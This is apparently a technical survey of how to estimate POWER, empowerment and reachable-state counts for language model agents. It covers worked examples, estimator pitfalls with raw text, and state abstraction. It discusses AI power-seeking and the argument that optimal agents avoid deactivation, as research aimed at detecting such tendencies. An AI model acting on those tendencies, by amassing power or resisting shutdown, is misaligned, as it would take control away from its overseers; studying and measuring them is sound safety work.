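# Estimating empowerment and option value in large and language-based environments

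## What power measures quantify, with exact values in a small world

In research on artificial agents, an agent's power is its ability to bring about a range of outcomes from its current situation. Several formal measures quantify this ability. One averages how well the agent could do over many possible goals, another measures how much information its actions can carry about what happens next, and the simplest counts the situations it can still reach. Researchers developed these measures on grids, mazes and small graphs, where a computer can calculate the values exactly. They now want to measure the power of language model agents in the same way. In these programs, a model trained on text reads a web page, a game description or a software tool's output, and writes its next action as text. Researchers can't compute the values exactly in these settings, so they have to estimate them.

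Most of the interest in measuring power comes from AI safety. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) argues that a quantitative measure is needed both to recognise an AI system that is amassing power and to notice that people are losing control, since they may lose it through many small transfers that each look unremarkable. The usual alternative is for a human or another model to read the record of an agent's actions and label some steps "power-seeking". These labels depend on what the reader already takes power to look like. For example, a request for an administrator password looks suspicious whether or not the password gives access to anything. Tests built around fixed tasks can miss an agent that is pursuing something outside those tasks, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language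 Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out. A measure that depends on the situation, rather than on one chosen goal or a reader's impression, would be a useful check on both the labels and the tests.

Such a number could also inform part of the dispute over instrumental convergence. This thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, holds that certain means, such as power, help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) argues that for most goals the best course of action includes avoiding deactivation, which is a problem for anyone who plans to switch off a misbehaving system. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replies that power can raise an agent's chance of reaching its goals without the agent pursuing it. For example,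 money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

A power measure gives direct evidence of whether a situation is useful for many goals. Combined with a record of behaviour, it can also help show whether an agent moved towards situations that score higher on the measure. It cannot settle how far an agent would go to gain power, or at whose expense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is sympathetic to the thesis that they will, but argues that the thesis has limited predictive use because many decisions offer options that no suitable notion of power ranks. According to the paper, the thesis predicts behaviour better where an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

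### States, goals and information

The measures all use the same model of an agent in a world, the Markov decision process. A *state* describes everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. On a shopping site, the state includes what is in the basket, what is in stock at the warehouse and whether the visitor has logged in. The text on the screen is an *observation*, the part of the state that the agent sees. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions, which may be random. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions, which for a language model agent is the transcript.

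A *reward function* R represents a goal by giving each state a number, its reward, and an agent with that goal tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value with γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent with γ = 0.99. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so γ works as a soft time horizon. The *optimal value* V∗(s) is the discounted total that the best policy for R collects on average, starting from state s.

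Some of the measures use information theory instead of rewards. The *entropy* H of an uncertain quantity is the amount of uncertainty in it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. *Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. For an action A and the next state S′,

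I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ given A)

Suppose someone flips a light switch up or down at random. If the lamp works, the switch's position determines whether the lamp is on, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, or if the lamp flickers on and off by itself, the mutual information is 0.

### The definitions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view of power common in philosophy, that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value already expresses how well an agent could achieve one goal from a given state. The natural next step is to draw many reward functions from some distribution and average, which gives the *average optimal value* of the state. Two things spoil this as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the starting state itself, over which the agent has no control, and it tends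 to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting the first reward and rescaling removes both problems, and the result is POWER, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the mean, over reward functions R, of [V∗(s) − R(s)]

Two simple cases show what the scaling does. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, where the agent stays put forever, it collects the same reward r at every later step, for a total of rγ/(1 − γ). The scaling factor cancels everything but r, so POWER is the mean of r, which is 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move once to a second state and remain there, it picks the better of two draws, and POWER is 2/3. POWER is therefore in units of reward per step. The discount factor drops out in these two cases, but not in all. Turner and colleagues also work out the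 case where the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

A POWER value means little unless the reward distribution is specified. If the distribution contains a single reward function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The independent uniform draw is a convention that favours no state over another, and is not meant to describe what real agents want. For a given distribution, Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. They prove that in worlds with certain symmetries such actions are optimal for most reward functions. They caution that the theorems concern optimal policies, which learned policies rarely are, and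 do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

Empowerment leaves goals out altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an animal or a robot, and one of their starting points was the board game Othello, where players had discovered the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude in general, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Klyubin and colleagues proposed to treat the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment is then the capacity of that channel, the most information that the actions could carry:

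Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; S′) starting from s

Here A may be a single action or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent senses at the end, so effects the agent cannot sense add nothing to its empowerment. If the agent can sense the full state, S′ is the state it ends up in.

Empowerment uses the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions because an even choice can understate the agent's options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. An agent that chooses evenly nearly always reaches the same state, so the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Giving the last action half of the probability raises it to one bit, the correct value for two distinct options. The maximum is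 called *potential* empowerment, while *effective* empowerment is the information that a particular policy's choices carry, which can be much lower. The paper suggests interpreting empowerment as the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes. In its three-state world with two actions, that number is 2 where each action has its own outcome, 1 in a dead end, and 1.71 in a state where randomness makes the two actions' outcomes overlap.

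The simplest measure is the *reachable-state count*, the number of distinct states that an agent can reach, with any probability above zero, within a given number of steps. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, call a version of it "discrete choice" and use it to train a helper that gives another agent more options without knowing what that agent wants. They note its weakness, which is that it ignores the probability of reaching each state. This does no harm in a deterministic world, where Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction *Empowerment*, show that empowerment is exactly the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

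### Three states compared

The measures differ even in a small world with three starting states, L, R and N, each with the same three actions. After one action, the agent reaches a final state and stays there. Each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

From L, each of the three actions leads with certainty to a different final state, like a web page with three working links. From R, all three actions lead to the same final state, as on a page where every button means "continue". From N, every action leads to one of the same eight final states, each with probability 1/8, like a page whose links all go to a random article.

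The counts are immediate: 3, 1 and 8.

The empowerment at L is 1.58 bits. If the agent picks evenly among its actions, the final state has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of entropy, and learning the action removes all of it. No other way of choosing actions gives a higher value. At R, the final state is always the same, so the empowerment is 0 bits. At N, the final state has 3 bits of entropy, but learning the action removes none of it, so the empowerment is also 0.

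An agent that ends in a final state with reward r collects γr + γ²r + … = rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by the factor in the definition of POWER gives r. So POWER is the average reward of the final state that the best policy reaches, whatever the discount factor. The best policy from L takes the largest of three draws. The chance that all three fall below x is x³, so the largest has mean 3/4 (for k draws, the mean is k/(k + 1)). R leads to a single draw, with mean 1/2. N leads to one of eight draws, but the agent doesn't choose which, so the mean is also 1/2.

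| State | What the agent's action does | Reachable-state count | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | selects one of three final states | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |
| R | leads to the only final state | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| N | nothing; chance selects one of eight | 8 | 0 bits | 1/2 |

N ranks first by a wide margin on the count, but L ranks first on both empowerment and POWER, with N and R tied. The rankings differ because the count does not depend on whether the agent controls the outcome. Eight outcomes are possible at N, but the agent cannot choose among them. If it could, N's empowerment would be 3 bits and its POWER 8/9, both well above L's values, and its count would still be 8.

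The gap of 1/4 between L and R is a simple case of *option value*, the value of keeping several outcomes available before knowing which one will be wanted. The gap exists only because the agent at L chooses after the draw settles the goal. If the agent had to commit to one of L's three final states beforehand, its expected value would be 1/2, the same as at R.

### Where exact calculation stops

The same calculation works in somewhat larger worlds. Klyubin and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 2005, and Salge and colleagues reproduce it. The agent is in a maze of ten by ten cells and can move in four directions or stay put. The maze has no randomness, so a cell's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach from it. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most cramped position, with 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits in the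 most open, with 46. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for all 500 states of a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. Empowerment was higher where the taxi could pick up or drop off the passenger, although the calculation included no goal or reward.

The first difficulty is that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n actions: 3,125 for five steps, nearly 10 million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. When outcomes depend on chance, the standard method for finding the capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to compare sequences with one another, and Jung and colleagues report that the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Without chance, a program can merge all the sequences that end in the same state and keep only the list of states, which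 is why the maze is easy. For a language model agent, even a single step is difficult because its actions are pieces of text, and there are too many to try them all.

The shortcut also assumes that someone can list the states. A web shop described by 40 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether an item is in stock or a customer has paid, has about a trillion states. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their count can hardly be estimated in practice in large or continuous state spaces. POWER is even harder to compute because its definition requires the best policy for every reward function in the distribution. Turner and colleagues note that finding the best policy for even one reward function is hard, and their software for computing exact values covers small worlds without randomness.

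Calculating empowerment also requires the transition probabilities, which the programmer wrote down for the maze. According to Jung and colleagues, early work on empowerment assumed that they were known in advance. On a live website, an evaluator has only samples of observed transitions, and small samples can mislead badly. If an evaluator who doesn't know how N works tries each of its three actions once, the trials end in three different final states with probability 21/32. The resulting table of actions and outcomes is then identical to the one for L, and a calculation that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gives 1.58 bits when the correct value is 0. Repeating each action many times would expose the mistake, but few agents return to exactly the same state of a website many times, and trying every action there may be slow, costly or irreversible. Jung and colleagues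 replaced the missing probabilities with a statistical model learned from observed transitions, but they did so in physical control problems with a few continuous variables and looked only three or five steps ahead.

Empowerment is harder to estimate in text because the same state can be worded in many ways. Song and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid, described as "at (1,2)" in one message and "at x=1, y=2" in another. A program that counts distinct strings treats these as two places and splits its observations between them, leaving too few for each. Song and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the descriptions in two small games, then estimated effective empowerment by counting strings. Compared with the values from uniform wording, the typical error was 0.30 bits in a grid world and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. These errors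 are large, since agents that reasoned step by step before acting had an average effective empowerment of 0.19 and 0.29 bits in similar versions of the two games.

The error can also make it look as if the agent has a choice when it has none. Suppose that the final page at R repeats the name of the button the agent pressed, and that nothing later depends on this name. The three buttons still lead to the same state, but they produce three different texts, so a program that compares texts will find a count of 3 and an empowerment of 1.58 bits, the same values as for L.

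## Choosing the quantity: what each measure says about the others

Two evaluators can measure the "empowerment" of the same agent on the same website and correctly get very different numbers. One may have measured what any agent could do there, and the other what this agent does. They may also have used different time horizons, or made different assumptions about whether the agent can revise its plan as it acts. These choices can change how situations rank, so an evaluator has to make them before choosing an estimator.

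### What to fix before estimating

The first choice is between potential and effective empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. A hiker with high effective empowerment goes down different trails on different occasions.

POWER raises the same issue, since its definition assumes the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. Their formal example compares two states. In the left state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The right state has an astronomical number of actions, two of which each lead to a different final state, while all the others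 lead to a third. With uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that has not found the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so the left state is better for this agent. A login form is similar, because a few strings open the account and the rest return an error page. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that replaces the best policy with the one the agent would come up with for each goal.

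The next decision is whether the agent fixes its actions in advance. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) uses the original form of empowerment, with a fixed sequence of actions. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) calls this form open-loop, because the agent chooses the actions without regard to the states it meets. Closed-loop versions replace the sequence with an *option* or *skill*. The agent commits to a policy, but its actions can still depend on what it observes.

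Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can differ. Suppose an agent opens a checkout page where the site randomly swaps the left and right positions of "buy" and "cancel". The sequences "open the page, click left" and "open the page, click right" each lead to a purchase half the time, so the choice of sequence carries 0 bits about the outcome. An agent that reads the labels before clicking can choose either outcome, which is 1 bit. Language model agents read the page before each action, so the closed-loop version usually suits them better. POWER always allows the policy to react.

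The horizon can be a fixed number of steps or a discount factor. With a fixed number, only the state at the last step matters, so two different routes to the same place count as one outcome. Turner considers such results a poor guide to an agent's control over its future and suggests measuring the information about whole sequences of states instead, though Turner prefers POWER. With a discount factor γ, the evaluator stops at each step with probability 1 − γ and looks at the state reached. Ji and colleagues show how much γ can matter in an eight-by-eight grid divided into two rooms by a wall with an opening at one end. Potential empowerment was highest in the middle of each room when γ was 0.5 and at the opening when γ was 0.95.

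Finally, the evaluator has to decide whose goals count. POWER needs an explicit reward distribution. Potential empowerment treats all distinguishable futures alike, while effective empowerment weights them by what the agent tends to do. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) prefer effective empowerment because they want an assistant to help with the futures a person pursues, not all possible futures. They train the assistant to increase the influence of a simulated person's actions. They also warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A family that decides to have a child gives up many possible holidays, but an assistant should not try to prevent that decision. When there are several agents, the evaluator must also specify whose power they are measuring.

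### Why a decisive agent can score near zero

Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the drop in uncertainty about the action from learning what happened next:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A given S′)

Here the agent starts from a known state s. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses this form to estimate empowerment with a model that predicts which action caused a transition. With a finite set of actions, the last term cannot be negative, so effective empowerment cannot exceed H(A), the randomness of the agent's choice.

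State L from the previous section is a page with three working links and a potential empowerment of 1.58 bits. An agent that follows one link 99 per cent of the time, and splits the remaining 1 per cent evenly between the other two, has an action entropy of 0.09 bits. Each link leads to a different page, so the agent's effective empowerment at L is also 0.09 bits. If the agent always follows the same link, its effective empowerment is 0. An agent that clicks at random has the full 1.58 bits, even if it doesn't know where any link goes.

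A low effective empowerment can therefore mean that the agent has few options, or that it has many and strongly prefers one. The entropy of its actions helps distinguish these cases. If the entropy is high and the mutual information is low, the agent's choices have little effect. An example is an agent that clicks at random in state N, where chance alone determines the outcome. If the entropy is low, we cannot tell from effective empowerment how many options the agent passed up.

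The ceiling also depends on whether the evaluator treats the agent's goal as part of the state. Suppose an agent at L receives one of three errands with equal probability, and each errand requires a different link. If the evaluator leaves the errand out of the state, the three choices are equally likely and the agent's effective empowerment is 1.58 bits. Once the errand is included, the choice is certain and the value falls to 0, although the agent's behaviour is the same. Song and colleagues give their agents varied goals to elicit varied behaviour, so the mix of goals affects the score even though their estimator never uses the goals as labels.

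Comparing effective with potential empowerment gives a better idea of how much of the available control an agent uses. Song and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum at γ = 0.9 for their two text games. Effective empowerment fell relative to this maximum as they increased the number of boxes in the grid from four to seven, or the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five. However, they calculated the maximum from sampled sequences of moves, so it appears to be the best that a single action could do, and a planned sequence might carry more information.

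### Potential empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, give potential empowerment a geometric meaning that covers worlds with chance. From a given state, every policy produces some probability distribution over future states. These distributions form a set, P(s). The distance between two distributions p and q is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when they are the same and grows as samples from p become easier to tell from samples of q:

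D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The theorem is that potential empowerment equals the radius of the set:

Potential empowerment(s) = the minimum, over all distributions q, of the maximum of D(p‖q) over p in P(s)

Empowerment is the distance from a central distribution q to the farthest reachable distribution, where q is chosen to make that distance as small as possible. Adding policies that produce only mixtures of futures already in the reachable set does not change this distance.

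Two states, A and B, show how this works. As in the previous section, the agent acts once and then stays where it lands, and the calculation uses only the final state. At A, the agent can choose between two destinations and always reaches the one it chooses. The set of achievable distributions runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its centre is (½, ½), and the distance from the centre to either end is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

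At B there are three destinations and an action aimed at each. An action reaches its target with probability 0.85 and each of the other two destinations with probability 0.075. By symmetry, the centre is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the distance to each extreme is

0.85 × log₂(0.85 ÷ ⅓) + 2 × 0.075 × log₂(0.075 ÷ ⅓) = 1.148 − 0.323 = 0.83 bits

So A has more potential empowerment than B, although B has more destinations. (If the evaluator uses Ji and colleagues' random stopping time, which can also stop at the starting state, both values shrink by the factor γ and their order stays the same.)

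The same quantity can also be interpreted in terms of attempts. Suppose the agent at A wants to reach a particular destination. It needs two attempts on average if it picks its action at random each time, and one if it commits to the right action. Halving the number of attempts again corresponds to 1 bit. Ji and colleagues prove that, in general, empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts.

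High potential empowerment can reflect access as well as position. In another of Ji and colleagues' grids, the agent could enter part of the space only if it carried a key found at the top of a hallway. An agent that sought states with high potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid, although it received no reward for holding the key.

### From bits to rewards, and the reversal

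Empowerment would be a convenient substitute for POWER if more bits always meant better results on an unknown goal. Ji and colleagues prove part of this. They draw a random reward for every state, let the agent pick the best of its skills for those rewards, and average the resulting reward over many draws. If J is this average best return and I is the mutual information between skills and future states, then

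J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

The formula uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.693 nats and each bit guarantees a return of about 0.34. The rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. In the standard case their variance equals the number of states, so splitting every state into two equivalent ones does not change the distribution of returns. The guarantee holds for any set of skills and any discount factor.

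The guaranteed return is only a lower limit, though, so a state with a higher guarantee can have a lower actual return. When only the destinations are counted as states, A has a higher guaranteed return than B (0.34 against 0.28) but a lower actual J (0.80 against 1.14).

POWER reverses the order as well. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER at A is the mean of the larger of two draws, 2/3 or 0.667. At B, an action aimed at a destination with reward r earns on average 0.85r plus 0.075 times each of the other two rewards. This is the same as 0.775r plus 0.075 times the sum of all three rewards. The best policy aims at the largest reward, which has a mean of 3/4, and the sum has a mean of 3/2:

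POWER(B) = 0.775 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 1.5 = 0.581 + 0.113 = 0.694

| State | Destinations | Chance of reaching the target | Potential empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| B | 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 bits | 0.694 |

The two measures disagree because they penalise failed actions differently. If the actions at B were perfectly reliable, B would match L, with 1.58 bits and a POWER of 0.75. A failure rate of 15 per cent removes almost half of the bits, because every outcome now leaves some doubt about which action caused it. But the agent still usually reaches the destination it wants, and when it misses, it reaches another that may be nearly as good, so POWER keeps more than three quarters of its advantage over a dead end's 0.5. With three destinations, the ranking is reversed whenever the chance of reaching the target is between about 0.78 and 0.90, a plausible range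 for a software tool that sometimes fails.

Ji and colleagues publish a similar pair, but their three-destination state is less reliable (23/30, or about 0.77). Its empowerment is 0.57 bits and its POWER is 0.6625, slightly below A's, so the two measures agree here. The ranking reverses only under Ji and colleagues' own rewards, which vary more in a world with more states. With equal reward variance in both worlds, the two-destination state has the higher J, by 0.56 to 0.55. An evaluator comparing two states this close therefore has to justify the reward distribution.

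Ji and colleagues also found that the guarantee becomes looser as the number of destinations grows. For two certain destinations, it is 0.34, compared with an actual J of 0.80. For 100, it is about 2.3, compared with about 25. The guarantee is most informative when an agent has firm control over a few distinguishable outcomes, so it is much less informative for a large website.

The guarantee fails entirely in continuous worlds. Ji and colleagues place any number of destinations within a tiny region and consider only rewards that change gradually with distance. The agent can tell the destinations apart, so its empowerment grows without limit as more are added, but all its choices earn nearly the same reward. Text creates a similar problem. An agent that can post any comment on a web page can produce an enormous number of distinct pages, but few goals depend on which one it produces.

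The guarantee can also fail in small discrete worlds if the rewards favour some states over others. Ji and colleagues construct a world where the agent chooses freely among many destinations, but the rewards vary only in ways that its choice does not affect. For instance, all the destinations may be equally good under every goal. Empowerment can then be arbitrarily high even though choosing brings no benefit. Real goals are often like this. Most people who use a web shop care a lot about whether an order goes through and very little about how the site sorts its reviews.

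### The earlier bound for effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues had already linked effective empowerment to reward in 2024, and Song and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use empowerment as a proxy for the capability of language model agents. Myers and colleagues define effective empowerment, E, as a discounted sum over time. Each term is the mutual information between one action and a randomly timed future state. Their theorem is

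√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here J is the agent's average return over random goals, e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Rearranging the inequality shows that J is at least (e/β)√E.

The theorem assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed, so that no state is favoured, and that every state remains reachable. It also assumes that the agent is noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected return), and that γ is close enough to 1, although it does not specify how close. Websites violate the reachability assumption whenever an agent sends an email or deletes an account, since it cannot return to the earlier state. It is also awkward that, for a given E, the guaranteed return gets smaller as β rises and the agent becomes more reliable.

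The proof's assumption that γ approaches 1 causes the most trouble for measurement. As γ rises, the future state lies further ahead. If every state stays reachable and the policy is fixed, the distant future no longer depends on the current action. The action is then informative about the future only because it gives some evidence of the agent's goal, which determines where the agent will spend its time. In this limit, a high value shows that the agent pursues a goal consistently, not that a single action has large effects.

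At a moderate γ, a single action can carry little information about a later state even when the agent has complete control. For example, an agent on a page with two tabs can open either one at every step, and chooses by tossing a coin each time. The evaluator checks which tab is open after a random number of steps, at least one. A single action carries 0.19 bits about that tab with γ = 0.5, 0.007 bits with γ = 0.9, and less than 0.0001 bits with γ = 0.99. If the agent could instead commit to a skill such as "always open the left tab", its choice of skill would carry 1 bit at any γ.

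Now suppose that the agent starts from a neutral page and has a lasting preference for one of the two tabs, each equally likely to be the preferred one. Its first action predicts every later state and carries a full bit. After that, the open tab reveals the preference, so the ceiling applies and later actions carry 0 bits. Even the full bit overstates the first action's effect, because an agent forced to open the other tab would switch back one step later.

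Song and colleagues also measure the information in single actions, but they average it over the states the agent visits instead of summing it over time. The theorem of Myers and colleagues does not directly cover such an average at a moderate γ, so Song and colleagues are right to present the link to performance as a hypothesis inspired by the theorem and to test it against task rewards.

A weaker guarantee still holds, because Ji and colleagues' theorem applies to any set of skills, and "take this action, then carry on as usual" can count as a skill. Single-action information therefore sets a lower limit on how much the agent could gain, on average over random rewards, from choosing that one action well. This limit applies at any γ, whether or not the agent is rational, and also after averaging over visited states. In the coin example at γ = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.0025, the actual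 gain is 0.08, and an agent that could stick to its choice of tab would gain 0.80.

This guarantee still requires discrete states and rewards that favour none of them. It also requires that the action cause the difference in what follows, which may not hold in recorded behaviour, as the example of the agent with a lasting preference shows. The guarantee concerns the value of one choice, so the number can be small even when the agent has a great deal of power over many steps.

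### Matching the question to the quantity

No single quantity is enough to answer every question about power, and some of the most natural questions require comparing two states or two agents. The last column of the table lists what a reader needs to know to interpret each number.

| An evaluator's question | Quantity to estimate | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How useful is this situation for many possible goals? | POWER | The reward distribution and γ |
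| How useful is it for goals that people have in practice? | POWER, with rewards based on those goals | Where the goals came from |
| How much control could a capable agent have from here? | Potential empowerment, with policies that react | The horizon and what counts as a state |
| How much do this agent's choices affect what follows? | Effective empowerment | The entropy of its actions and the mix of goals |
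| What could this agent achieve with what it knows now? | POWER, with the agent's own policy for each goal | How the evaluator obtained those policies |
| Did an action open up new options? | The difference in POWER or potential empowerment between the states before and after it | The horizon and goals, which must be the same for both states |
| Which outcomes are still possible at all? | The reachable-state count, with a list of the states | The horizon, and that the count ignores probabilities |
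| Is an AI system reducing a person's control? | The person's POWER or potential empowerment, with and without the system | How the system behaves and what would happen without it |

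## Deciding what counts as a state in text

All the formulas so far take the set of states as given. On a website, an evaluator has only the text of the pages and must decide which texts count as the same state. A rule for deciding this is called a *state abstraction*, and every power measure depends on that rule.

In state R, all three buttons lead to one page. If that page repeats the name of the button pressed, and an evaluator treats the three versions as different states, R has the same count and empowerment as L. R's POWER also rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the same as L's, because each version now has its own random reward and the agent can pick the best. A fourth button would raise R's POWER to 4/5, above L's, although the agent at R still controls nothing of consequence.

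Splitting states can also lower POWER. Suppose each of L's three final pages comes in four wordings, and the site picks one at random. If every wording has its own reward, the agent can only choose among averages of four rewards. POWER at L then falls from 0.75 to about 0.62, even though the agent's real options haven't changed.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the agent's design and the task determine the states. He is responding to critics who conclude that POWER rests on arbitrary modelling decisions. He quotes one who imagines a student writing about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two courses of action ever lead to the same state, so the map of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and all states have the same POWER. Turner replies that someone could similarly claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is secretly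 a vast number of different states, but this would be a false claim about how the program encodes the screen.

For language model agents, Turner's reply brings back the problem with the blog. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents commonly use their full history of observations and actions as the state. Histories branch with every action and never merge, so if the agent always has the same number of actions and the site responds predictably, POWER is equal everywhere, even just after the agent has lost its password. Turner's more useful point is that treating two situations as different states allows a goal to value one above the other. An evaluator can therefore ask whether any goal under study depends on which of two pages the agent reaches, or whether the pages lead to different options later.

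### How counting strings fails

The simplest rule treats two observations as the same state only if their texts match exactly. *Direct estimation* then counts how often each action in each state leads to each later state, converts the counts to probabilities and calculates the mutual information between actions and later states. This gives a good reference value when the states are known, but it can fail in two opposite ways with raw text.

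Suppose an agent visits R 300 times and presses each of the three buttons 100 times. It always reaches the same confirmation page, but the page prints a new order number each time, so every outcome text occurs once. Each text in the table of counts then identifies the button pressed, so H(A given S′) is 0 and the estimated mutual information equals H(A), which is 1.58 bits. The correct value is 0. When every outcome text is unique, the estimate measures only the entropy of the actions, whatever the buttons do. If the agent had pressed one button 99 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two, the estimate would be 0.09 bits.

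Now suppose the starting page also prints the exact time. Each starting text then occurs only once, so the action never varies within a starting text and the count gives 0 bits. This happens to be correct for R, but the count would also give 0 bits for L, where the correct value is 1.58 bits.

Between these extremes, the count-based estimate depends on how often a starting text recurs. With three equally likely actions and unique outcomes, it averages 0 bits for texts seen once, 0.67 bits for texts seen twice and 0.96 bits for texts seen three times. These figures are the same for L and R. At R, collecting more data makes the estimate worse.

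Exact matching does work in some simulated environments. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses it in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The method runs the same task many times from the same start and groups identical observations to compare the different actions the agent took after them. Observations recur because agents loop or return to an earlier page. But a live website with clocks and changing recommendations seldom shows exactly the same text twice. *STAPO* (2026), which also groups steps for training, matches structured observations exactly and free text by similarity.

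Matching texts can also hide different states. A search page may look the same whether or not the agent's session has expired.

### Variables, page structure and similarity

An evaluator can instead list the facts that matter, such as whether the agent is logged in, which files it owns and how much money it can spend. States then recur often, and anyone can inspect the list. But the list may leave out something important. If it omits administrator rights, for example, an agent can acquire them without any change in its recorded state.

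Some of these facts come from earlier pages, so the evaluator must remember them. Chittepu and colleagues do this with a short program that updates the state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. A language model proposes changes to the program, and a search procedure favours versions that give the agent less to read without making it fail more often. The programs cut the agent's input by up to 71 per cent in ALFWorld and up to 57 per cent in ScienceWorld, a text environment for science tasks. Success rates did not change detectably (estimated change +1.7 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

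The programs are readable, which is a real advantage for an evaluator. However, they only have to preserve one agent's success at given tasks. A program can pass this test while discarding a link to the administrator panel that no task requires, and for a power measure that link may be the most important thing on the page. An evaluator who borrows this method should test the programs on a much wider range of goals. (A language model can also write the variables as part of a model of the whole situation, the approach in the next section.)

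Software testers face a similar problem when they use a crawler to explore a website and need to know whether a page is new. A common method compares the page's DOM, the tree of elements a browser builds from the page's code, with those of earlier pages. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Web Application Security Testing* (2020) describes exact comparison as too strict for near-duplicates. Alternatives include removing content that changes when the page reloads, or describing a page by its links and forms. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021) defines functional near-duplicates as pages whose differences do not alter the overall functionality of either. If a crawler treats them all as new, it may never finish, because exploring each one can create more.

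Identifying states by page structure is a good way to filter out changes in clocks and advertisements. But it can also miss differences in power, since a bank's payment page has the same links and forms whether the account holds £10 or £10,000.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (2023) trains a classifier on embeddings to distinguish near-duplicates from new pages. The crawler stores a page as a new state only if the classifier judges it different from every page stored so far. These comparisons may not produce consistent groups, because page 1 can resemble page 2, and page 2 resemble page 3, while pages 1 and 3 count as different. The number of states can therefore depend on the order in which the crawler finds the pages.

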